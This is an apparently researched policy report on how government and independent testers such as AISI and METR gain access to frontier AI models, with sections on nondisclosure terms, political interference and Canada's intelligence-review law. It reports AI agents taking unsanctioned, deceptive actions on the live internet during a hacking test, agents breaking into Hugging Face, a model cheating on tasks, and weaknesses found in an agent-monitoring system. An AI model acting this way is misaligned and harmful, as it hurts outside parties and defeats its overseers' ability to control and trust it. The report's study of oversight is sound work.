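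Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic reported vulnerabilities from AISI's tests in their 2026 launch documents and named the models. The companies evidently do not insist on keeping all the findings secret, though they chose what to include.

In a House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026, one member said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models "regardless". The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models and said that the government had advised companies on how to protect themselves, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She did not say whether Anthropic had fixed the weaknesses before release. Testers almost always find some way round a model's safeguards, so releasing a model after such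 a finding is not necessarily reckless, but Anthropic alone decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

### The tests of July 2026

AISI's most candid publication concerned a test that went wrong. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* says that between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models. It counted 19 such actions in 10 of the runs:

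- Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for 2, both in one of its 35 runs.

AISI found no evidence that the activity caused real-world harm. Its security team noticed the activity on 28 July, and AISI published its account on 4 August, a date given in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A week is very quick for a government body, whereas British ministers have held up some committee reports for months or years.

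The report named both developers and said that behaviour this autonomous and deceptive was new. AISI also criticised itself for letting the agents use the internet without monitoring designed for the test, misconfiguring some of the tasks, and not reconsidering these risks quickly enough as models improved. It planned an outside review by METR.

This is good evidence against the idea that AISI habitually spares developers, though it is weaker than it first appears. AISI could not have kept the matter quiet for long, because it had to tell GitHub, the software platform the agents had used, and people outside government had dealt with the agents directly. Much of the fault was also AISI's own. A finding that only AISI and the developer knew about, and that the developer wanted to keep private, would be a harder test of AISI's independence.

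On the same day in October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's work as independent of its own. Readers could compare the two analyses, which is rarely possible in AI testing. Anthropic could also present its interpretation alongside AISI's from the start.

### Ties to developers and to ministers

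AISI advertises on its website that its staff include "senior alumni from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford". Those from AI companies know how developers build and test models and where a company might cut corners, but they may also have friends at their former employers and expect to return. Research on bank regulators found that movement between regulators and industry had mixed effects, and nothing in AISI's published work shows a staff member treating a former employer leniently.

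AISI is also close to the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became AISI's interim director in September 2025. Its early advisory board included the head of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. In Transformer's view, these connections help AISI influence policy despite its lack of formal powers. CAISI's results in June 2026, by contrast, seem to have had little influence on the people making the decision.

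But ministers want investment from the AI industry as well as advice about its risks. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs in July 2026 that the government's AI growth zones, which make it easier to build data centres, had supported more than £28 billion of private investment. The chair of the Business and Trade Committee pointed out that many of the beneficiaries were American, according to the committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). A minister seeking such investment might prefer a report that upset nobody. AISI has not described any such pressure, but outsiders would find it difficult to detect.

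People move from government to developers too. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior lobbying job with Anthropic in 2026 while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). ARIA does not test models, so the case offers little evidence about AISI's findings, but it does show that government and AI developers draw on a small group of people.

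Parliament has had some difficulty getting a meeting with AISI. In a letter titled *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that AISI had then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. The letter gives only the committee's side, and AISI was dealing with the July incident for much of that time. But because the testing regime is voluntary and its terms are private, parliamentary questions are one of the few ways outsiders can check the testers.

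### Washington's request to test first

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The Financial Times then reported that the company had not given the model to AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI before a release (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Anthropic had said at the launch that only some American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with developers, including Anthropic, which did not explain why AISI had not received the model.

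Politico supplied a likely explanation on 24 September, when it reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Its sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle. A British official confirmed the news to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head was among the officials reported to have stopped CAISI's publications.

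The American official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems before sharing models with partners. The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

The security argument has some force, because a few weeks' head start with a model that is very good at finding software flaws could help American defenders fix theirs first. But giving a model to AISI, a small government institute in an allied country, is very different from releasing it in Britain. The July incident might have made Washington more nervous about AISI's security, although the official gave a different reason.

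It is harder to judge whether the policy was really so well established. AISI had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June. De Zoete confirmed that it also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its launch in the first week of September (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*). Both cases fit a rule of American tests first only if US agencies had finished early enough to leave AISI some time. But as early as 8 July, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee said that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in recent weeks.

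If AISI's turn comes after the US agencies', it may not get to test a model before release. Suppose the US agencies take three weeks and the developer launches the model the day after they finish. The developer has then complied with Washington's request and has never formally refused AISI.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) went further than the evidence by linking the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Politico described the request as covering new models generally, and the clearest known loss is Mythos 5.1.

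The episode ended informally, as it had begun. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carried Reuters' account, says that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. The public learned of the request and its withdrawal from newspapers, so it is unclear why the administration reversed course or whether any conditions remain.

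AISI therefore lost early access to one important model, and perhaps to others that nobody has reported. It kept its access to OpenAI's Astra and its working relationship with Anthropic, which was still helping to investigate the July incident. De Zoete said in September that AISI retained "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers", and that seems to have been true, but good relations did not secure early access to every model. Anthropic appears to have followed a request that carried no announced penalty. Three months earlier, the US government had cut off Anthropic's models at 90 minutes' notice, and few companies in that position would have put a foreign institute first.

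While the American objection lasted, the goodwill arrangement failed to give AISI access to at least one model, and AISI had no formal means of insisting on it. Access resumed once the objection ended.

### Whether testing should be a legal duty

British ministers have moved away from a commitment to legislate. In June 2025 an MP asked about mandatory testing before release, and the minister Feryal Clark answered in July that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In April 2026 Narayan, asked about compulsory independent assessments of dangerous systems, said that Britain believed in regulating most AI at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In July 2026 the government told the Lords about a "regulation for growth Bill" and named AISI as its source of knowledge about what models could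 do (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Ministers have not ruled out a legal duty. Narayan told MPs on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). But he noted that AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Mythos 5.1 weakened that argument two months later. On 4 September, Onwurah wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

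There are three main arguments for keeping the system voluntary.

The most practical advantage of voluntary testing is speed. AISI and a developer can agree to test a new kind of model without waiting for a decision on whether an act of Parliament covers it. A law would have to define which models it covered. eWEEK points out that it would also have to specify whether a test applied to the model alone or to an agent with tools, passwords and internet access, a distinction that barely mattered in 2023. A statute could leave such details to regulations that ministers can update, but someone would still have to write those regulations, and companies could challenge them in court.

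**Candour** is the argument ministers make most often. The minister told the Lords that AISI had early access because developers respected the institute. Narayan wrote in March 2026 that close collaboration "enables information-sharing to mitigate risks" and had helped AISI find many vulnerabilities (Parallel Parliament). A developer under a legal duty might have a lawyer check each document and hand over only what the law required. It might not volunteer the design of its safeguards or take the time to explain a strange result. The argument is serious because AISI's best work has depended on details that no outsider would have known to ask for.

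But a legal right and a good relationship can coexist, as they do for bank examiners. The New York Fed's experience suggests the risk is instead that examiners value the relationship so much that they stop using their power. Developers also find it easiest to be candid when the news is good or the flaw is easy to fix, so the voluntary system offers least protection when a developer has found something alarming and would rather not share it.

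The third argument is that developers are **free to leave**. The main ones are American or, in Google DeepMind's case, American-owned. If Britain demanded too much, they could launch there later or not at all, and AISI would then see less than it does now. Britain is also a smaller market than the European Union, which already has legal powers to examine models. But companies that accept European rules have shown they will tolerate some compulsion to reach customers, and a requirement to share models they already share would be a small burden. The threat to leave is more believable against a power to block launches, which the Lords critic wanted, than against a right of access.

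A British law would also have done less in September than its supporters might hope. Anthropic had not offered Mythos 5.1 in Britain, so a duty covering models launched there would not have applied. A broader law could have reached the company through its other British business, but Anthropic would then have faced conflicting demands from two governments, and the United States could have responded with export controls. Even the statutory Intelligence and Security Committee can lose access to material when a minister wants to protect a foreign government's secrets. A legal duty would help AISI most when the developer itself was reluctant to give access. If the American government was the obstacle, Britain would probably also need an agreement with the United States that guaranteed AISI access to a model before its release and set a deadline for American testers to finish.

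## METR's published terms: what a nondisclosure agreement does to a tester's report

Neither CAISI nor AISI has published the detailed terms on which developers let it test unreleased models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit with no legal powers, has disclosed much more about the terms it accepted, so its reports are the best public evidence of how an NDA affects what a tester writes.

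METR also takes no money from the companies it assesses. Donors, including AISI, pay for most of its work, and it has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. METR does not accept donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. According to its *Updates* page, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Developers give it free use of their models, which it valued at about $400,000 for a single investigation in August 2026. But METR depends on developers mainly for access, and the experiment in Gujarat did not test that kind of dependence.

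Its terms have differed from one project to the next:

| Published | Work | What the company could do to the public text |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 | Approve or refuse it |
| October 2025 | Review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk | Review it before publication, under a mutual NDA |
| May 2026 | Frontier Risk Report on four companies | Remove its own non-public information, or leave the project unnamed |
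| June 2026 | Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Approve or refuse it |
| August 2026 | Investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | Remove non-public information, except the general scope and terms of the work |

The terms did not improve steadily. In May 2026 METR was pleased that no company could veto its report, but the following month OpenAI again had a right of approval.

### What OpenAI's contracts cover

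OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. They are illustrative, so METR's own contract may differ. Under these excerpts:

- A tester may publish research only after OpenAI has approved it in writing.
- Confidential information includes anything the tester creates or discovers by using a model that OpenAI has not released to the public.
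- The terms of the agreement are confidential too.

The second provision covers what testers find as well as what OpenAI gives them. If a tester found that an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon, that finding would be OpenAI's confidential information. The excerpts make an exception for disclosures that a law or a court requires, but none for a tester who believes the public is in danger.

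Many of the results stop being confidential once the model is released. But the definition treats each version of a model separately, and developers rarely release the helpful-only versions that testers learn most from about dangerous abilities. Results from those versions could stay confidential long after the launch.

METR published its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation on 26 June 2026, 13 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public. If the same definition applied, almost everything METR had learned from using the model was still confidential when it published the summary.

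The principles OpenAI set out for outside assessors in September 2026 include giving the company time to fix what assessors find before they publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit. It makes less sense for a finding that bears on whether OpenAI should release the model at all, since the report may come out after the launch.

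### Two statements about the same review

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement on both GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. In a footnote to the GPT-5.6 Sol summary, METR wrote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check for confidential information but would not approve conclusions about safety. METR said it made no changes to its "conclusions, takeaways or tone" as a result of the review. But it added that OpenAI would have had "the legal right to block" any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

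Both statements can be true, because one describes what OpenAI did and the other describes what it could have done. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

METR had given a similar assurance about its GPT-5 report. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what had been cut from the report and said none of the cuts affected its conclusions or tone. They included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist", a set of assumptions that METR asked OpenAI to confirm. They also included some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI six days before publishing. The cuts left readers with less material for checking METR's conclusions.

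Readers have several reasons to be cautious about the assurance that nothing important changed. METR could not have enforced an informal understanding if OpenAI had objected to a conclusion. OpenAI also describes a broader review than METR does, covering factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, and a company could easily call an unwelcome judgment about risk inaccurate. METR knew while writing that OpenAI would have to approve the text, so it might have left out a sentence it expected to have to fight for, and OpenAI would then have had nothing to cut. If OpenAI had blocked a whole report, there would be no published footnote disclosing it, though there is no sign that this has happened.

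The right to block could also have applied to METR's main conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated that the model could complete software tasks about 11 hours long if its attempts to cheat counted as failures, and more than 270 hours long if they counted as successes. METR considered none of its figures reliable, so it relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of others.

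However, METR did publish an embarrassing result, and OpenAI's staff approved the sentence reporting it. METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software.

### Judging what Anthropic cut

Anthropic has asked METR to review several of the reports it writes on the risks its models pose. The first argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotaging people's work in ways that led to catastrophe. In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR both the full text and the version it planned to publish, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

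Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts as well as the argument. METR had to consider how extensive the cuts were, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were sound, whether the cuts struck a fair balance with the public's interest in transparency, and whether they mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found the cuts fairly small, clearly marked and justified.

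METR could tell readers how much the missing information mattered, which readers can't learn from the asterisks in the British committee's reports. It identified one group of cuts, about differences between models and the computing power used to train them, as material to its assessment. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power.

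METR had other advantages that Rockefeller lacked in 2003. Anthropic let it ask follow-up questions and discuss the model with Apollo Research, which had tested an early version. One question concerned Anthropic's claim that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

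METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power. It had planned to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to METR's checklist, to see whether they gave the same account. By the time it published, it had done only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR published the checklist's questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

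METR's final review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier version. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime. The fixes improved Anthropic's report, but readers could easily have underestimated how much had been wrong if METR had not given the earlier figures. Anthropic reviewed METR's text under their NDA and made no changes.

A developer could also change its report after receiving a favourable review. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, the 11 February version and a revision it received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to publish something close to the revision, and promised to update its review if any differences materially affected its opinions.

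METR gave its harshest verdict in its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found that a survey Anthropic cited about the use of its models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

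This is good evidence that METR can criticise a company it needs. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November, so it doesn't seem to have lost access as a result.

### The option to leave unnamed

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them.

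METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its secrets METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, but only for information. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some details in response to their comments.

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could withdraw silently until it had approved the disclosure of its information. A company could therefore have read a damning private report and withdrawn without the public learning that it had taken part. The published report names four companies, and it would name the same four if a fifth had withdrawn this way.

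The option to withdraw may have been necessary to get the project started. METR couldn't compel companies to take part, the pilot had no established template, and Google and Meta might have refused to join if they couldn't leave. But the option also means that the report is evidence only about the companies that stayed, and readers can't assume that others would have done as well.

The companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves. METR told readers about a cut only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this judgment was subjective. It removed a number of "interesting pieces of color" without marking the cuts. The British committee cannot choose which cuts to disclose.

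### The investigation at OpenAI in August 2026

METR got unusually detailed evidence about the Hugging Face break-in, but within a narrow scope. OpenAI set the dates METR could examine and requested one of the seven agreed questions. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how thorough the company's own investigation was, and how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training.

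The day before METR and OpenAI reached their agreement, METR described publicly what such an investigation should involve. According to The Decoder, METR said investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, METR got transcripts and interviews but could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers.

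OpenAI was more generous in other respects. It originally planned a two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice after they pointed out problems with the data. The number of transcripts they had rose from about 285 to about 1,300. The researchers got better records by criticising an incomplete set, which the Senate staff had difficulty doing at the CIA.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also explains how OpenAI's limits affected the public text. The private report to OpenAI included more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets, which let readers distinguish them from the agents' own words.

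OpenAI also gave feedback on matters other than confidentiality, and in response METR made corrections and edited the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Two months earlier, METR had said that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol summary led to no changes in tone. Some of the August edits may have made the report fairer, and METR stood by its conclusions. But emphasis and tone influence what journalists take from a long technical report, and outsiders cannot compare the draft with the final text.

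### How good relations affected METR's decisions

METR acknowledged in the Frontier Risk Report that its reliance on "strong working relationships" with companies had influenced the project's design, including the option to withdraw silently. That reliance also made METR less willing to contest the companies' cuts.

METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried to avoid inviting obvious comparisons between companies' abilities or safety.

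A careful author would drop a weak and irrelevant claim anyway. Dropping such claims matters only if METR was less strict with flattering ones, and METR does not say whether it was. The lack of comparisons was probably a greater loss to readers. Someone choosing between two companies' products, or a legislator deciding which company needs attention, would want to know which had the weaker controls. AISI's trends report had the same drawback because it left out the names of models.

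METR also admitted that its researchers on the Hugging Face investigation knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and cut the report. Their reasoning is understandable, because the public could end up knowing less if one severe report kept outsiders from seeing the next incident. But the same reasoning would apply to every later report, so a tester could keep postponing the severe one.

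These admissions are the most direct evidence available that depending on a company for access makes a tester more lenient. METR describes being lenient only in how hard it fought cuts and how it treated marginal claims, and it says its conclusions were sound. Nobody else can properly check that account without the private reports.

The confidentiality policy that METR described in February 2026 also limits what its staff say in conversation. They may comment on a developer only on the basis of public information. Except in official communications, they should avoid general statements, such as that no company is close to a particular ability. They should also avoid confirming that METR does not have access to something, because people could work out what it does have. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

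### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

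Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said he had received no further details, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

OpenAI rejected this on 9 October. It said an investigation had found that the dismissed researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

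The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled or which rule they broke. Korbak's account and the company's could describe the same conduct, if he told METR something he thought his job allowed him to share and OpenAI disagreed. A company is entitled to discipline someone who gives away its secrets, and METR's promise of confidentiality does not authorise every employee of the company to share them.

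METR might be able to help, since it was the other party to Korbak's communications. But its policy bars staff from commenting on a developer based on non-public information, and its agreement with OpenAI may well do the same. Wyden was in a similar position in 2013, when he knew Clapper's answer was wrong but could not say so.

### What happens to an evaluator's sources

METR relies on a developer's employees to explain the company's records. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, partly to find out how the company had selected the transcripts. It praised them for being forthcoming. Employees can also alert an investigator to a problem that nobody thought to include in the agreed questions.

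After the dismissals, an OpenAI employee has reason to wonder whether a frank answer to METR could get them fired. The safest course would be to send each question to the legal department. METR would still get answers, but they would probably come more slowly and include less volunteered information. This could happen even if OpenAI was fully justified, because its public explanation leaves unclear how much employees may say.

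The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni made much the same argument in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They wrote that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is" and that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they had before. They had an obvious interest in criticising their dismissal, and no one has published independent evidence of how OpenAI's staff reacted.

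The dismissals did not end METR's work with OpenAI. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. Most or all of that work may have taken place before the dismissals, but in November OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR and three other organisations to assess the company from the inside (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI evidently still wanted METR's involvement, but the agreement does not show how freely individual employees now speak to METR.

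A written rule stating which employees may talk to an evaluator and what they may share would help. Anthropic's 2025 arrangement included some of this by letting METR contact employees privately and arrange individual interviews. But Anthropic first asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system, so managers may have known who some of them were.

### What carries over to government testers

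METR's experience suggests that independent funding does not by itself remove the pressure on testers to be agreeable. AISI and CAISI are publicly funded, but like METR they need access from developers. They could therefore also accept cuts to their reports that they might otherwise have fought, or avoid comparing companies, even if no developer threatened them.

A government may feel less pressure to accommodate developers. A developer that refuses METR risks little more than criticism, whereas one that refuses a government may prompt legislation or lose goodwill it needs elsewhere. But governments have other reasons to be accommodating, such as wanting to attract investment.

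If a government institute accepted a definition of confidential information as broad as the one in OpenAI's excerpts, its testers could not reveal their own findings. American testers who did so would also risk prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act. It is not publicly known whether CAISI has accepted such a definition.

Government testers are less free than METR to explain their own limits. METR needs a developer's permission to reveal confidential terms, but it has no superior who can forbid a critical footnote. It can also test openly available models without involving the developer and publish the results, as it did with several DeepSeek models. CAISI produced reports on DeepSeek's models too, until administration officials stopped it from publishing. A government tester's report may therefore be blocked by either the developer or the tester's own superiors.

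Both institutes could still adopt METR's practice of telling readers who reviewed a report, whether anything was cut, and whether the cuts affected the conclusions. OpenAI has published parts of its own contracts, and four competing companies accepted METR's account of the terms they worked under. An equally general statement from a government institute seems unlikely to reveal a trade secret. It could also be short, since METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol was a four-paragraph footnote.

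## Laws that give overseers a right of access: Canada, Britain and the European Union

METR, AISI and CAISI all test unreleased models by agreement, so a developer can refuse them access. Canada and Britain have each given a watchdog a legal right to see the files of their intelligence agencies. The European Union has given its officials a similar right to information about general-purpose AI models and, if that is not enough, to the models themselves. Canada's law is the most useful to study, because the watchdog has published unusually frank complaints about how agencies have responded to the law.

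### What Canadian reviewers are entitled to see

The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) began work in July 2019. It can review any activity of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) or the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's counterpart to the NSA and GCHQ. It can also review national security work in any other part of the federal government.

Justice Canada's *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Act* (2019) entitles the agency (NSIRA) "to have access in a timely manner to any information" that a department possesses or controls. This right overrides other acts of Parliament. For reviews, it expressly includes privileged legal advice, so a Canadian reviewer could have demanded the kind of secret legal opinion that the White House kept from Congress during the NSA's surveillance programme. Officials must also supply any documents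 and explanations that NSIRA considers necessary. NSIRA, rather than the department, decides whether information is relevant.

The only exception is for cabinet confidences, such as papers that record ministers' private deliberations. In June 2024 a minister defended the exception on the grounds that Parliament had written it into the law, and said the Prime Minister had taken the exceptional step of allowing some cabinet documents to be disclosed (openparliament.ca (2024)). The exception is much narrower than British ministers' powers to withhold information from the Intelligence and Security Committee. But the government can still use it to withhold what ministers knew and why they approved an operation, and the government decides when to waive it.

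NSIRA also has more control over its reports than the British committee does. According to NSIRA's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), no minister or senior official can edit its findings. It must still consult departments about information that could harm national security if published, which gives them some influence. For its 2021 report, NSIRA asked CSE how many cyber operations the government had approved that year, and CSE replied that publishing the number would be harmful. In *Unpacking NSIRA's 2020 Annual Report*, Parsons had objected to a similar refusal a year earlier because CSE had already told a journalist that it was carrying out such operations against foreign criminals.

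### Who searches the files

The act does not define "access" or "timely", as Parsons pointed out. NSIRA thought it should be able to search CSE's databases itself, but CSE preferred to run the searches and hand over the results.

NSIRA (2022) reported that it sent its requests to a CSE unit that handled outside reviews. The unit had CSE employees look for the documents, and CSE then checked the results for relevance before releasing anything. NSIRA complained that this check undercut its legal authority to decide what was relevant. It also caused long delays, which NSIRA thought the pandemic only partly explained. During 2021 NSIRA proposed several trials of direct access, but the two sides could not agree on a workable arrangement for any review.

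Internal NSIRA records from the same year described more bluntly a culture of "resisting and impeding" reviews at CSE, and estimated that waiting for information added about three months to a typical review, according to Bronskill (2023), in *‘Systemic difficulties’ hampered review of Canada’s cyberspy service*. A member of NSIRA had raised the problem with the defence minister in January 2021, but a briefing note written late that year still called the relationship "poor".

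CSE said it had complied with every request, and one of its deputy chiefs attributed the trouble to "growing pains". That is probably partly right, since NSIRA was new and had a much wider remit than the commissioner who had previously reviewed CSE. But compliance is a limited defence when CSE itself decides which documents answer a request. In March 2023, nearly four years after the law took effect, CSE began a pilot project that gave NSIRA independent access to files related to its reviews.

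CSIS, which is subject to the same law, was more open. For one review of CSIS's operations to disrupt threats, NSIRA staff searched the relevant database themselves. They then asked for specific documents that appeared to be missing, and NSIRA reported high confidence in what it had seen. CSIS was probably more open because it was used to giving reviewers direct access to its systems, as it had done for the committee that reviewed it before 2019. The wording of the act cannot explain the difference, since it applies to both agencies.

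### How NSIRA responds to delay

NSIRA cannot fine a slow department, so it has relied mainly on publicity and on complaints to more senior people. In its 2020 annual report it promised to attach a "confidence statement" to each review, saying how complete it believed its information was. Parsons saw a risk that an agency which had withheld documents could dismiss a critical finding by arguing that NSIRA itself had little confidence in the evidence.

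That could happen, but leaving out the confidence statement would be worse. When Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee cleared GCHQ in 2013, it relied on lists that GCHQ had compiled, and ministers quoted the conclusion without mentioning this. A confidence statement would have made it harder for them to leave this out.

NSIRA's *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Annual Report 2022* (2023) set out a more systematic approach:

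- For each review, NSIRA grades a department on seven criteria: how promptly it answers, the quality of its answers, access to its systems, access to its people, access to its premises, its professionalism and its willingness to volunteer information.
- A tracking system records every late reply.
- If delays continue, NSIRA sends advisory letters to senior officials and eventually to the minister. It may attach the letters to its final report, where the public can read them.

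NSIRA sent five of these letters in 2022, three to CSE and two to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. The border agency resolved its delays promptly after hearing that a letter was on the way. So the threat of embarrassment can end delays, at least where slow approvals cause them and the department has no strong wish to hide anything.

In its report on 2024, NSIRA noted encouraging progress by several departments but called inconsistent disclosure "routine" and said that some institutions still resisted its access rights. It had taken complaints to ministers "with mixed results", and was looking for a way to tell the public about delays as they happened, without waiting for an annual report.

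### A refusal that took three years to resolve

The best-documented refusal involved the RCMP. In May 2016 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman El-Bahnasawy, an 18-year-old Canadian with a history of mental illness, when he travelled to the United States with his family. He later pleaded guilty to plotting terrorist attacks in New York. His father complained that the RCMP had helped the FBI to entrap him, and NSIRA took over the complaint in January 2020.

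Craig Forcese, the NSIRA member in charge, asked the RCMP in January 2022 for any legal advice it had received about the case. The RCMP refused that April because of a difference between two sections of the act. The section on reviews names solicitor-client privilege, the rule that protects legal advice, while the section on complaints overrides "any privilege under the law of evidence" without naming solicitor-client privilege. Government lawyers argued that this omission left legal advice protected in NSIRA's complaint investigations.

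Forcese finished a report without the legal advice, finding that the RCMP had mostly acted appropriately, and kept the remaining questions open. In February 2024 he issued a summons. The attorney general asked the Federal Court to cancel it and lost on 27 June 2025. In *Attorney General of Canada v. Osama El-Bahnasawy* (2025), the judge agreed that a law must be "clear, explicit, and unequivocal" to override solicitor-client privilege, but held that the section on complaints met this test.

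An overseer without a legal right of access could not have issued a summons or gone to court. But nearly three and a half years had passed since the request. A delay that long would make a right of access almost useless for deciding whether to release an AI model, since developers now launch new ones every few months. The dispute also shows a risk for anyone drafting a similar law for AI. The drafters named a protected category in one section but not in another, which gave the government an argument that it took a court to reject.

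A right of access can also fail because of gaps elsewhere in the law. In December 2025 NSIRA revealed that it had cancelled a review of CSIS because NSIRA's staff lacked legal protection, according to Unpublished's *Intel watchdog cancelled CSIS review because of lack of legal protection* (2025). Forcese and NSIRA's executive director said this was the only such cancellation so far, but they expected the problem to affect other reviews of subjects likely to lead to civil lawsuits. Such subjects presumably often involve someone who believes an agency has harmed them.

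### Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner

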